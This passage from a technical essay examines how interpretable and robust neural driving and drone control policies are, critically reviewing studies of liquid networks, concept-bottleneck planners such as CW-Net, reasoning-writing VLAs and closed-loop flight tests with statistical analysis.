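| CT-RNN | Fixed time constant | 0.390 | 0.315 |
| LTC | Variable conductance | 0.666 | 0.662 |
| LC-NA | Variable capacitance | 0.477 | 0.428 |
| LC-SA | Variable capacitance | 0.462 | 0.533 |
| LRC-NA | Both variable | 0.652 | 0.693 |
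| LRC-SA | Both variable | 0.645 | 0.766 |

(NA and SA stand for neural and synaptic activation. In an SA cell, each outgoing synapse has its own squashing function. In an NA cell, all of a neuron's synapses share one.)

In the table, both LRC versions correlate more than 1.5 times better than only three of the seven other cells in summer and five in winter, although the paper's caption gives this margin over all the other models. The ordinary LTC has the highest value in summer, but the standard deviations of 0.24 to 0.32 make its difference from the LRCs too small to be meaningful. In winter the LRCs beat it by 5 and 16 per cent. A clearer pattern is that the three cells with variable conductance scored well above the rest, which suggests that variable capacitance matters less for this measure.

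The measure is questionable, though. The caption calls it a correlation with the road, but the calculation uses the policy's own steering, so a policy that steers badly could still score 1. A network of 19 identical copies of the steering command would also get a perfect score, but inspecting them would reveal nothing about how the command arises. A useful neuron can also score zero. For example, on a road that winds smoothly from side to side, a neuron that tracks how quickly the bend is tightening has no correlation with the bend, but the policy may need it to start turning in time.

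Farsang and Grosu also measured how stable saliency maps are when noise is added to the image. For each season, they used the structural similarity index to compare 1,600 pairs of VisualBackProp maps, made with and without noise. This index multiplies comparisons of brightness, contrast and structure, and equals 1 for identical images. The LRC networks had the most stable maps, while cells with only variable capacitance did about as well as the LSTM and its relatives. Hasani had earlier found, over 200 images, that the NCP had the most stable maps of the four networks in the road test. Stability doesn't show that a map is correct, because a map that always highlighted the middle of the image would be perfectly stable regardless of what the policy used. The index also tests the perception head rather than the neurons behind it, because of how VisualBackProp works.

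In the 2026 paper, Farsang and Grosu found that networks of the simpler cells became harder to interpret when given extra neurons to match the LRC's number of parameters. They suggest that having few neurons forces each one to learn something more meaningful.

### An intervention that can refute a role

An engineer has to change a neuron to find out what it does. Hasani did this with LSTMs in a separate part of the thesis. The method isolates single cells from a trained network, feeds them simple signals such as a step or a sine wave, and ranks them by the speed and size of their response. Disabling cells and measuring the loss of accuracy, known as ablation, then shows how this ranking relates to the cells' importance. The roles of neurons in the NCP, by contrast, come from plots of the network's normal activity.

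A made-up policy shows why the difference matters. Neurons A and B are both at 0 on a straight road and both rise to 0.8 in a certain left-hand bend, and the output is

y = 0.001 · A + 0.025 · B

Both neurons correlate perfectly with the steering, so an inspector might write "produces left turns" beside either of them. Before intervening, the engineer writes down what would count against this role for A: if holding A at its straight-road value reduces the command in the bend by less than half, the claim is wrong. The same recorded images then go through the policy again:

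| Intervention | Curvature y | Radius of the bend |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0208 | 48 m |
| Hold A at 0 | 0.0200 | 50 m |
| Hold B at 0 | 0.0008 | 1,250 m |

Holding A reduces the command by only 4 per cent, which refutes its role. B passes.

The corresponding claim for the real controller is that interneuron 1 contributes to left turns. If so, holding it at its average straight-road value should weaken the steering in left bends and change little elsewhere. Setting it to its left-turn value on a straight road should make the car steer left. The claim fails if the steering command barely changes, if right turns change just as much as left turns, or if holding any other interneuron has the same effect. Similarly, keeping command neuron 1 active during a left turn should disturb the turn.

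For such a test to be reliable, the software has to hold the neuron through all six solver steps for each image, since otherwise the equation starts to pull it back. The hold must begin well before the bend, because a command neuron with a time constant of 0.2 seconds takes six images to complete 63 per cent of its response to the change. The engineer should only use values that the neuron reaches in normal driving, because the network's reaction to an impossible value is weak evidence of its usual behaviour.

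Redundancy is harder to deal with. If the made-up policy used y = 0.026 · max(A, B) instead, holding either neuron would change nothing, but holding both would reduce the command to zero. So when holding one neuron has no effect, the policy can do without that neuron, but the neuron may still contribute to the command. The 92 per cent result from the PCA suggests that redundancy is possible in the NCP, so pairs are worth testing too. Excluding the motor neuron, there are 153 pairs, which a computer can easily test on recorded images.

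Recorded images isolate the neuron's effect because every run receives the same input, but they don't show whether the effect matters on the road. Without correction, losing neuron A in the first example would move the car about 19 centimetres sideways over 22 metres, but a policy that steers back would probably correct the drift long before that. To find out whether the car needs a neuron, an engineer has to repeat the test in closed loop, starting in a simulator.

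### From the neurons back to the camera

The tests can establish how a neuron affects the steering, but not what triggers it. To help narrow down the trigger, an engineer can intervene on the perception head's 32 unnamed numbers. Replaying a drive 32 times, each time holding a different number at its average, shows which numbers the command depends on. Each number comes from only one of the head's eight final maps, so the engineer can look at that map alone instead of the average that VisualBackProp uses.

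To find out what an important number represents, the engineer has to change the image itself. The engineer can remove the grass verge, move a shadow or repaint the road surface, and see which changes affect the number. These tests can rule out an interpretation, but they can't confirm one completely, because the number may also respond to something nobody thought to change. With a concept bottleneck, engineers instead train the network to produce quantities that people have already named.

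## Building human concepts into a large driving planner

A robotaxi's *motion planner*, which chooses the car's path and speed for the next few seconds, is often a network too large to study neuron by neuron. Engineers can still make part of it readable with a *concept bottleneck*, a layer of human-named quantities that the network's decision has to pass through.

### How a concept bottleneck works

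Human experts usually define the concepts in advance, as MIT's *Improving AI models’ ability to explain their predictions* (2026) explains. For driving, they might choose "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". The network then has two parts:

c = g(x) and y = f(c)

Here *x* is the sensor data, *g* is the large network that estimates the concepts, *c* is the list of estimates (usually probabilities), and *f* is a final stage that calculates the decision *y* from those estimates alone. Each training scene comes with labels for the concepts that apply, and training reduces

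total error = decision error + λ · concept error

where λ sets how much the concepts matter relative to the driving. Engineers can also train *g* first and then train *f* on its outputs.

Suppose a planner has two concepts, *s* for "stopped vehicle ahead" and *b* for "close to cyclist". It scores three possible trajectories and picks the one with the highest score. In one scene, s = 0.9 and b = 0.1 (all the numbers are invented):

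| Trajectory | Score | In this scene | With s set to 0 | With b set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 1 − 3s − 2b | −1.9 | 0.8 | −1.7 |
| Slow down | 0.6 − s | −0.3 | 0.6 | −0.3 |
| Stop | s | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |

The car stops. If an engineer sets *s*, the estimate of a stopped vehicle, to 0 and reruns the final stage, the car keeps its speed. If the engineer sets *b* to 0 instead, the car still stops. The estimate *s* therefore caused the stop. This test is like holding a neuron at a fixed value, except that *s* had a name before training started.

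### Fitting CW-Net into an existing planner

CW-Net (concept-wrapper network) is a module inserted into the middle of an existing planner, so a planner that already works doesn't have to be replaced with one built from scratch around a bottleneck. Researchers from MIT and the autonomous vehicle company Motional published it in *Nature* in September 2026. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the planner condenses camera and lidar data into a summary of the car's surroundings. CW-Net translates this summary into concepts and forces the last part of the planner to use them. In the main version of CW-Net, that last part scores possible trajectories, according to The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*.

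The module has to recognise the concepts, which it learned from 130 million driving scenes with several labelled concepts each. At the same time, it has to mimic the original planner's decisions, so that adding it doesn't make the car drive worse. A training objective for this can have the same form as the one above, with the original planner's choice as the target instead of a human driver's.

Software probably produced most of the dataset's labels, because labelling 130 million scenes by hand, at ten seconds each, would take one person about 180 working years. If so, "close to cyclist" means within whatever distance the labelling rule sets, and a safety driver should know that distance before relying on the display.

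Mimicking the original planner also limits what the explanations apply to. MIT News reports that CW-Net works "without altering the original deep learning model". But a planner whose final stage depends on concepts is a different function from the original, even if the two nearly always choose the same trajectory. The concepts can faithfully explain only the version that contains them. If a company let the original planner drive and used the wrapped one just for the display, Rudin's objection to separate explanations would apply again. Tomov (2026), in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, says that the concepts directly determine the driving. (Momchil Tomov works at Motional and is one of the two senior researchers on the project.)

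Building human concepts into the planner appears to reduce performance only slightly. Tomov reports that CW-Net's driving capability differed by less than 1 per cent from that of leading driving algorithms in the team's benchmarks. That is encouraging, but an average can hide rare failures. If one planner fails in 1 of 1,000 scenes and another in 5, their success rates differ by only 0.4 percentage points, but the second planner fails five times as often.

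Concept accuracy needs similar care. The Rundown notes that the paper's supplementary results show errors in concept classification, so an active concept doesn't establish what is on the road. A single accuracy figure can also mislead. Suppose a cyclist is close in 1 per cent of scenes, and the classifier detects 90 per cent of them but also raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of the other scenes. In 10,000 scenes, it raises 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones. Its overall accuracy is 95 per cent, but only 15 per cent of its alarms are correct. For each concept, an engineer should therefore ask what share of cases the classifier misses and what share of its alarms are false, at the rate at which the concept occurs in real traffic.

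### The cyclist and the traffic cone

The researchers put CW-Net in a Motional robotaxi and tested it on a private track with a safety driver. They used an earlier, experimental planner with known gaps, which the explanations could help expose.

The car stopped whenever it approached a cyclist, but the display showed a low activation for "close to cyclist". The safety driver had reasonably assumed that the car had detected the cyclist and planned the stop, and became more cautious around cyclists after noticing the low activation.

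Later analysis showed that the caution was justified. The car's perception system had detected the cyclist, but the team had not configured the experimental planner to receive information about cyclists. The planner was choosing trajectories that would have hit the cyclist, and a separate emergency braking system stopped the car when it got too close. (The account from MIT News says that the model wasn't properly configured to detect the cyclist, which blurs the difference between perception and planning.)

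This is the best evidence for CW-Net, because every stop looked like a success, so watching the car would never have revealed the problem. A driver who knows that only the backup is working can slow down or take over sooner, and an engineer knows to check the planner's inputs.

The case also shows that a driver can't tell from the display why an activation is low. It can be low because the planner lacks the information or because the concept classifier has missed it, and only the later analysis settled which had happened here. The concepts also couldn't explain the braking, which came from an emergency system outside the planner. Tomov writes that if the car brakes, a concept triggered it, but this is true only of the planner's decisions. A light showing that the emergency brake had intervened would have explained the braking more directly, and a display of concepts should probably include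 one.

In another test, the car repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. The display instead gave the reason as "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no such vehicle. The car still stopped after the researchers removed the cone. Motional attributes the false vehicle to the planner's training data.

Here the explanation could be faithful to the planner's computation even though it was wrong about the road. If the planner stopped because it represented a vehicle that didn't exist, an engineer needs to see "approaching stopped vehicle". But removing the cone only rules out the cone as the cause of the stop. To confirm that the concept caused it, an engineer would set the concept to zero on the recorded data, as in the table above, and check whether the planner's output changes to driving on.

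### What the user studies measured

A few incidents on a track can't show whether explanations help people in general, so the team also ran studies online. The Rundown describes two of these studies, one with nine experts from Motional and 30 non-experts, and another with 99 people after attention checks. The larger study compared concept explanations with information about speed and steering. The researchers reported that the explanations helped people predict the car's behaviour in both studies, including surprising events in the larger one.

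The comparison with speed and steering is sensible, since people might otherwise do better simply because they had more to look at. But in the study's recordings from public roads, a person was driving the car, so the planner's concepts can't have caused its movements. The study is therefore evidence that concepts help people anticipate what a car will do, but weaker evidence that they help people understand this planner.

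Predicting from a screen is also easier than intervening from the driver's seat. Safety drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities, and at 50 km/h a car travels 14 metres a second. Nobody has yet shown that CW-Net reduces crashes. According to the project's web page, as reported by The Rundown, it is a proof of concept tested in a limited number of scenarios with one type of planner, and a production display must not distract the driver.

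A repeat of the study could add a group that sees deliberately wrong concepts. Comparing this group with the others would show how much harm a faulty display does, which matters because the classifier makes errors. Researchers outside Motional should run the repeat, because Motional employees, including the chief executive, helped write the paper.

### How information gets past the concepts

Eoin Kenny, the paper's lead author, told MIT News that CW-Net is "causally faithful in how it makes decisions" and that this provides certain guarantees. If the final stage receives only concepts, the structure guarantees that every decision passes through them, but not that the numbers in the concept layer represent only the concepts they are named after.

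The extra information is called *leakage*. For example, the cyclist label is 1 whenever a cyclist is close, on either side, but a planner needs to know the side to steer away. During training, the network could learn to output 0.90 for a cyclist on the left and 0.99 for one on the right. Both count as "yes", and the lower value adds little to the concept error (0.105 instead of 0.010, with the usual logarithmic penalty). The final stage can then steer right if the number is below 0.945 and left if it is above. The display shows "close to cyclist" in both cases, and a safety driver would mistake the difference between the numbers for a difference in confidence.

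Leakage also makes interventions less reliable. An engineer who sets the concept to 1 to see how the planner reacts to a cyclist would unknowingly also signal to the planner that the cyclist is on the right. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes this problem and notes that leakage makes models harder to interpret.

Researchers have started to measure leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and Harbron, 2025) defines one score for unintended information about the task and another for information that leaks between concepts. In the example, suppose cyclists are equally likely to be on either side. Once a cyclist is close, the decimals carry one bit of information about the side, while the true label carries none.

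Such scores are estimates, though. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) found that the stability of its measure depends on the classifier used to detect the hidden information. The measure was tested mainly on synthetic data, where the researchers control how much information leaks. For a driving planner, a low score may only mean that the classifier was too weak to detect the leak.

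One remedy is to round each concept to 0 or 1 before the final stage uses it. A cyclist on either side then produces a 1, so the value of that concept no longer indicates which side the cyclist is on. But the planner needs that information to steer correctly, so the engineer has to add a concept such as "cyclist on the left" or accept worse driving. An incomplete list of concepts therefore either worsens driving or makes training more likely to encode the missing information somewhere hidden.

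*Concept embedding models* represent each concept with multiple numbers instead of one, which improves accuracy. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* argues that they may be less interpretable than ordinary bottlenecks because they tend to leak more. Parisini and colleagues found several kinds of leakage in them, one of which is built into the design. For a safety display, a single rounded number per concept is the better starting point, provided that the list of concepts is long enough.

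### Active concepts that change nothing

A concept can also be active without affecting the decision. Suppose the planner in the first table had a third concept, "passenger pickup", that added the same 0.5 to all three scores. The display could show an activation of 0.99 for this concept, yet it would never change which trajectory the planner chooses. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) uses passenger pickup as its example of this problem and proposes a related design, CCW-Net (Causal Concept Wrapper Network).

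CCW-Net relies on *mediation analysis*, a statistical method that separates an effect into the part that passes through a given variable and the part that doesn't. Suppose adding a stopped vehicle to a scene reduces the planned speed from 12 to 2 metres per second. An engineer runs the new scene again but holds "stopped vehicle ahead" at its old value, and the speed drops only to 10. Therefore, 8 of the 10 metres per second of reduction passed through the concept, and the other 2 bypassed it, perhaps through leakage into a different concept.

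The paper uses this analysis to train and test the network. For each combination of concept labels, the test calculates how much of the output each concept caused. This is more informative than an average over all scenes, because a concept may matter at junctions but not on motorways. The researchers evaluated CCW-Net on aircraft control, driving and image classification, and say it is the first deep network to use mediation analysis as a training objective.

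Any team with a concept bottleneck can use the test without retraining. The team can then show the safety driver how much each concept changed the decision instead of how active the concept was. In the cyclist case, the driver would have learned that the concept had little influence on the plan, which is closer to what they needed to know.

### Planners that write out their reasoning

Any fixed list of concepts will leave out unusual situations, such as a mattress on the motorway or a police officer waving cars through a red light. Some newer planners therefore produce written explanations. NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1, from 2025, is a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), a network that combines images and language with movement commands. It generates a short explanation of which manoeuvre is needed and what in the scene calls for it, and then generates a trajectory. NVIDIA trained it on driving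 scenes with written causal explanations, and then used reinforcement learning to reward text that agreed with the trajectory. By the company's own measure, the reinforcement learning improved this agreement by 37 per cent.

Agreement between the model's explanation and its action is useful, but it doesn't show that the explanation is faithful, because the images could lead the model to write "slowing for a pedestrian" and separately lead it to slow down. Tomov likewise warns that natural-language explanations may not be accurate.

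The 2025 paper *More Than Meets the Eye?* tested whether driving models use the reasoning they write. The study trained vision-language models to reason and then plan. Removing information about the car's own motion and its navigation instructions made planning much worse, but removing the written reasoning made little difference. The paper suggests that the reasoning is a by-product of training rather than a step in planning. This is a serious warning for anyone who wants to use such text in a crash investigation, though the models were trained for the study and the result may not apply to Alpamayo.

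Results from robot arms are more favourable. *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, also from 2025, found that learning to write out reasoning improves a model's internal representations, and that using the text to select an action helps further. The text can therefore contribute to the action, but much of the benefit may come from training. Learning to write explanations can improve a model's driving even if a particular explanation is wrong.

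Six days after the CW-Net paper appeared, Motional (2026) released more training data of this kind in nuReasoning, an open dataset centred on reasoning in rare driving situations. Better examples should make the sentences more plausible, but checking whether they also become more faithful requires a separate test. An engineer can change "slowing for a pedestrian on the right" to "the road ahead is clear", keep the images the same, and generate the trajectory again. If the car still slows by the same amount, the sentence didn't cause the slowing. If the trajectory changes, the text has some influence, although the model may react oddly to text that contradicts the images.

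### Finding and changing features inside a large model

Engineers can also skip the text and look for meaningful directions in a VLA's internal activity. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) does this with units in the model's feedforward layers. Each active unit adds a fixed pattern of numbers to the model's internal state. The researchers compared these patterns with the patterns the model uses for words, and found some that matched ideas such as speed and direction. Changing the activity of those units while a robot was moving altered its behaviour without retraining, in simulation and on a physical robot arm.

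That is causal evidence that a feature can influence movement, but it doesn't show that the feature produced any particular movement. A unit that matches "slow" may also affect how the robot grips an object. The tasks were mostly slow manipulation, so it is unclear whether the method can explain why a car brakes in traffic.

The three approaches suit different people. A safety driver who reads 240 words a minute needs almost four seconds to read a 15-word sentence, and a car at 50 km/h travels 52 metres in that time. An engineer, by contrast, can run the same scene hundreds of times.

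| Method | What a safety driver can do | What an engineer can do | What can mislead them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck, such as CW-Net | Notice that the car's behaviour and its concepts don't match, and take over sooner | Set a concept to another value and see whether the plan changes; find missing inputs | Leakage, missing concepts, and systems outside the planner |
| Written reasoning, such as Alpamayo's | Learn about unusual situations, mostly before or after a manoeuvre | Search logs for odd explanations; edit the text and generate the plan again | Text that agrees with the action without causing it |
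| Internal features of a VLA | Nothing directly | Change a feature and measure the effect on movement | Features with several effects, or with names that fit only some situations |

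## Testing robustness in closed loop

Readable neurons and named concepts can help an engineer see where a policy might fail. To find out whether it does, the engineer has to let it control the machine in conditions that differ from those in its training data. Changing one condition at a time is best because it makes it easier to trace a failure to its cause.

### Six conditions to change

A drone trained to fly to a chair is a convenient test case because people can easily move the chair, hide it or surround it with other chairs.

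| Condition | How to change it | What can mislead the tester |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Keep the task and the starting distance, and move to places less and less like the training site | The places also differ in light and in how clearly the target stands out |
| Range | Start from two and three times the training distance | At three times the distance the target covers a ninth of the pixels, so the camera may be the limit |
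| Image quality | Change noise, brightness, contrast and colour in the live camera feed | With recorded images, the test only measures whether the commands stay the same |
| Occlusion | Cover half of the target, or turn it round | A policy that often failed with the target in full view has little left to lose |
| Decoys | Add objects with the target's colour or shape | With a single decoy, a policy can pick the right object by luck |
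| Movement | Move the target along a fixed course and count the checkpoints reached | An average may leave out the flights that never found the target |

Before the first flight, the engineer should write down what counts as success, the time limit and the number of flights. Flights at the training site provide a reference. When comparing several networks, the engineer should alternate between them so that they all fly in similar light and wind, and the person judging the flights shouldn't know which network is in control.

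### A drone trained in the woods

Chahine, Hasani and colleagues (2023) ran all six kinds of test in *Robust flight navigation out of distribution with liquid neural networks*. They trained networks on recordings of a human pilot flying a drone in a wood, then had the networks fly it there and on the MIT campus. Each network received colour images of 256 by 144 pixels and output velocity commands.

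In summer, autumn and winter, the pilot flew between five targets, including a camping chair, a storage box and a remote-controlled car. Software split the recordings into segments, each covering the approach to one target. The networks were trained first on all the targets and then on a single one.

The researchers also changed the training images. They chose a random brightness, contrast and saturation for each sequence, kept these constant throughout the sequence, and added random noise to every image.

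The software then created artificial flights, each from a single image that contained the target. It cropped the image repeatedly, moving the crop from the edge towards the target and shrinking it. When enlarged to the same size, the crops look like a video from a drone that turns towards the target and approaches it. The turning command was 0.01 times the target's horizontal distance from the centre in pixels, so a target 50 pixels to the right gave a command of 0.5. The climbing command was 0.01 times the vertical distance, and the forward command was proportional to the size of the crop. Each artificial flight ended with still images and a command of zero, to teach the drone to stop.

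These flights enlarged the training set more than 2.5 times, so more than half of the data came from this rule. The rule is as readable as the small steering tree in an earlier section, which suggests an obvious alternative in which a network only locates the chair and the rule does the steering. Chahine and colleagues ruled out object detectors because they wanted agents to learn the task without labelled objects. But the software needed the target's position in each image to make the crops, so the training still used some information about objects.

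### The six networks and the rules of the test

All the networks had the same design of perception head, which reduced each image to 128 numbers. They differed in what came next:

- the LSTM, with its trained gates;
- the ODE-RNN, and the similar GRU-ODE, which is built around a GRU;
- the TCN (temporal convolutional network), which slides filters over recent inputs instead of carrying a hidden state;
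- the NCP, with sparsely wired LTC neurons;
- the CfC, here with the same sparse four-layer wiring as the NCP.

For each architecture, a search program tried 40 combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and the number of neurons. The researchers kept the combination with the lowest sum of training and validation loss. Both are open-loop losses, which are a weak guide to closed-loop performance. The researchers report one final network per architecture and no repeated training.

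Each flight started about 10 metres from a red camping chair, which appeared equally often on the left, in the centre and on the right of the image. A flight succeeded if the drone settled within 2 metres of the chair and kept it in the centre of the image for 10 seconds. It failed if the chair left the image for good or if the drone hadn't arrived after 30 seconds. Each network flew 40 times in each of four places, for a total of 960 flights.

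The Training Woods were the site of the recordings. In the Alternative Woods, the chair stood in a neighbouring part of the wood with a different background. The Urban Lawn had buildings, windows and reflective metal in view. The Urban Patio was paved with brick, and the researchers added other chairs as decoys, including red ones. The success rates were:

| Network | Training Woods | Alternative Woods | Urban Lawn | Urban Patio |
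|---|---|---|---|---|
| CfC | 85% | 95% | 90% | 67.5% |
| NCP | 100% | 95% | 57.5% | 52.5% |
| LSTM | 82.5% | 92.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| ODE-RNN | 62.5% | 82.5% | 17.5% | 25% |
| GRU-ODE | 50% | 17.5% | 32.5% | 17.5% |
| TCN | 7.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The networks sometimes did better in less familiar scenery. The CfC did slightly better on the lawn than at the training site, and the ODE-RNN did much better in the Alternative Woods than in the Training Woods. Light, wind and the visibility of the chair probably had a large effect as well.

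### How much 40 flights can show

A success rate from 40 flights is an estimate, and another 40 flights would give a different one. A 95 per cent confidence interval shows how far off it might be. The Wilson formula works well for small numbers:

(p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here *p* is the observed success rate, *n* the number of flights and z = 1.96. On the patio the CfC succeeded in 27 of 40 flights, so p = 0.675. The formula gives 0.660 ± 0.139, or 52 to 80 per cent. The same calculation for the three best networks in the two urban places gives:

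| Network | Lawn | 95% interval | Patio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CfC | 90% | 77–96% | 67.5% | 52–80% |
| NCP | 57.5% | 42–71% | 52.5% | 37–67% |
| LSTM | 62.5% | 47–76% | 27.5% | 16–43% |

On the patio, the intervals of the CfC and the LSTM don't overlap, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference between them. The NCP's interval overlaps with the LSTM's, but that alone doesn't make them equal, so it is better to calculate an interval for the difference. The difference is 25 percentage points, with an interval of roughly 4 to 44, so the NCP tested was probably better than the LSTM there, though perhaps only slightly.

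On the lawn, the LSTM succeeded in two more flights than the NCP. That difference is far too small to show that the LSTM is better, and it is no evidence that the NCP is.

The NCP reached the chair in all 40 flights in the Training Woods, but the interval for its true success rate still extends down to 91 per cent. Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many flights.

The formula assumes that the flights are independent, but flights on one afternoon share the same sun and wind, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. More importantly, the intervals only describe these particular trained networks, not how the results would vary if someone trained another CfC or LSTM on the same data.

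### Is the robustness exclusive to liquid networks?

Chahine and colleagues claim that "this level of robustness in decision-making is exclusive to liquid networks", in both their LTC and CfC forms. The lawn results contradict this, because the CfC had a success rate of 90 per cent but the NCP only 57.5 per cent, which the LSTM also reached. Both liquid networks beat all the others at only one of the two urban places, the patio. They also did so in the two woods, but there the smallest lead, over the LSTM, was a single flight.

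The range test looks better for the claim. The drone started 10, 20 or 30 metres from the chair in the Training Woods, with ten flights per network and distance:

| Network | 10 m | 20 m | 30 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| CfC | 100% | 90% | 20% |
| NCP | 100% | 50% | 10% |
| LSTM | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| ODE-RNN | 80% | 10% | 0% |
| GRU-ODE | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| TCN | 5% | 0% | 0% |

Even with only ten flights per network, the CfC's 90 per cent success rate at 20 metres (interval 60 to 98) is clearly above the LSTM's zero (0 to 28). The NCP's single success at 30 metres is too little to draw a conclusion from. The table also gives the TCN a success rate of 5 per cent, which ten flights can't produce, so either the TCN flew more often than the paper states or the figure is wrong. This discrepancy doesn't affect the comparison between the better networks.

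Two of the four rival networks did too poorly at the training site for their failures elsewhere to show much about generalisation. The TCN almost never reached the chair there, and the GRU-ODE reached it half the time. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of liquid neurons from that of sparse wiring, because both liquid networks were sparsely wired and, as far as the descriptions show, none of the others were. Farsang and colleagues later found that sparse wiring alone was enough for a network of ordinary neurons to stay on the road in a simulator.

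The study didn't include a transformer, the architecture behind most recent large models, or a large vision model already trained on other images. Chahine and colleagues argue that large models need too much computation for a drone, which was fair for the small computer on board. But transformers can be small, and in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) trained one with 2.0 million parameters to steer a simulated car. Three of those four researchers also worked on the drone study. "Exclusive" is therefore too strong a word for a comparison of six networks, one of each kind.

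The evidence supports a narrower claim, that the CfC tested flew considerably better in unfamiliar places than the LSTM tested. This is a problem for anyone who wants liquid networks for their transparency, because the CfC lacks most of the LTC's readable constants and had the worst result on five of six interpretability measures in the driving comparison by Wang and colleagues.

### Occlusion, decoys and moving targets

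In the remaining flight tests, the CfC was again usually ahead, and the NCP was sometimes no better than the LSTM. On the lawn, the researchers turned the chair by 90 and 180 degrees, then covered half of it with a black curtain. Turning it halved the LSTM's success rate. At 90 degrees the NCP lost about 40 per cent of its successes, so both networks succeeded in roughly one flight in three, while the CfC stayed above 80 per cent. With the curtain, the CfC's success rate fell to 60 per cent, and the LSTM lost 60 per cent of its successes. The NCP and the ODE-RNN did as well as they had with the chair in full view, but the ODE-RNN had succeeded in only 17.5 per cent of those earlier flights.

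In a test with decoys, the drone had to visit three chairs in a row, past a blue bin, a yellow chair and two red chairs of other makes. The CfC completed 70 per cent of its runs (14 of 20) and the LSTM 30 per cent. These figures also depend on the software that decided when the drone had reached a chair. It did so when the saliency map of the network's perception head contained a large enough bright patch, and then lifted the drone by 1.6 metres so that the next chair came into view. A network could therefore fly to the right chair and still fail because its map was too faint. The weather during the test is also unclear, because the paper describes extremely bright sunlight and, a few lines later, a cloudy day.

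To test tracking, people moved the chair around a figure of eight with checkpoints 5 metres apart. The CfC followed it for 8.8 checkpoints on average and the LSTM for 5.8. But these averages leave out runs in which the network never found the chair. On a sports field with glare and strong wind, only the LSTM, the NCP and the CfC found it, and the CfC did so more than twice as often as each of the others. Multiplying the share of runs that found the chair by the average distance would give a fairer score. It would favour the CfC even more, but would not improve the NCP's position against the LSTM.

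The researchers tested the effect of image quality on recorded images rather than in flight. They fed the images to each network with and without changes in noise, brightness, contrast or saturation, added up the resulting velocities to get two paths, and measured how far apart the paths ended. The CfC's paths moved least under all four changes. Because this open-loop test measures only consistency, a network that always commanded "straight ahead" would get a perfect score. The LSTM was among the most stable networks after the liquid ones but did badly on the patio, so this test shouldn't replace flights.

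### From a simulated room to real flights

Quach, Chahine and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Splatting to Real World Flight Navigation Transfer with Liquid Networks*, tested a harder change, from simulation to reality. They used a phone to take 430 photographs of an indoor flight room, then turned these into a three-dimensional model by *Gaussian splatting*, which represents a scene as millions of small, blurred, coloured blobs. A computer can draw the model from any position, so a simulated drone can fly through it and record nearly photographic images.

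The drone had to fly to a coloured sphere, stop in front of it, then turn left if it was red and right if it was blue. An automatic controller with access to the true positions supplied the correct commands. Every training flight began with the sphere at an edge of the image so that the data would contain recoveries.

The researchers compared three CfCs with an LSTM. One CfC trained on images at irregular intervals, at rates between 1 and 10 per second, and received the elapsed time as an input. The others trained at a constant 3 or 9 images per second, and the LSTM at 3. These are the success rates, with 100 simulated flights and 40 real flights per network in each place:

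| Network | First target, simulated room | Real room | Campus lawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| CfC, irregular intervals | 96% | 75% | 50% |
| CfC, 3 per second | 79% | 55% | – |
| CfC, 9 per second | 64% | 55% | – |
| LSTM, 3 per second | 72% | 12.5% | 0% |

For the real room, the intervals are 60 to 86 per cent for the best CfC and 5 to 26 per cent for the LSTM. This large difference agrees with the 2023 study, but four of the five researchers also worked on that study, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. The LSTM had 25 times as many parameters in its control network as the CfCs, so a smaller LSTM might have adapted better to the real room.

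The benefit of irregular intervals is less certain, since the difference between 75 and 55 per cent could just about be due to chance. But timing clearly can matter. In a plainer simulator run at 3 images per second, the CfC trained at 9 images per second completed an average of 2.3 out of 100 checkpoints, compared with 83.4 for the CfC trained at 3. The real drone ran at only about 2.6 images per second. A team should therefore measure the finished machine's image rate and test the effect of any difference from the training rate.

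The study also tested networks that were trained on the plainer simulator's images and then flown in the photographic one. None completed the first target in more than 23 per cent of flights. Liquid neurons did not make the policy robust to the change in visual appearance, and the realistic training images were essential.

### The same network, trained five times

Quach and colleagues also trained the irregular-interval CfC five times with the same settings, on the plainer simulator. For comparison, they trained five LSTMs that received the elapsed time as an extra input. The table gives the average number of checkpoints each network completed on the 100-checkpoint course, with each type sorted from best to worst:

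| Network | CfC | LSTM with elapsed time |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 94.4 | 9.9 |
| Second | 94.2 | 9.8 |
| Third | 7.2 | 6.2 |
| Fourth | 5.1 | 3.3 |
| Worst | 4.5 | 0.6 |
| Average | 41.1 | 6.0 |

Two CfCs nearly finished the course and three failed early. They had the same architecture, so the difference came from chance in training, such as the random starting weights. A team that trained only one network of each type would find the LSTM ahead about one time in three (8 of the 25 possible pairs).

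Part of this spread is the effect of a long course. If a network passes each checkpoint with probability *p*, the average number it completes out of 100 is

p · (1 − p¹⁰⁰) / (1 − p)

This is 9 for p = 0.9 and 95 for p = 0.999, so a moderate difference in reliability at each checkpoint becomes a large one over the whole course. Single-target results fit this explanation. When the sphere started in a corner of the image, the two good CfCs succeeded in all 100 trials and the three poor ones in 84, 89 and 73.

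On this single-target test, five ordinary LSTMs averaged 95 per cent and the CfCs averaged 89. The LSTMs were at least as good at the task they had trained for, but fell behind when they had to continue to the next target or operate in a new place. The CfC has a real advantage in those two situations, but only if the particular trained network is one of those that perform well.

The training data mattered about as much as the choice of network. When the researchers halved the range of starting positions, so that the sphere never began near the edge of the image, five newly trained CfCs averaged only 5.1 checkpoints, no better than the LSTMs.

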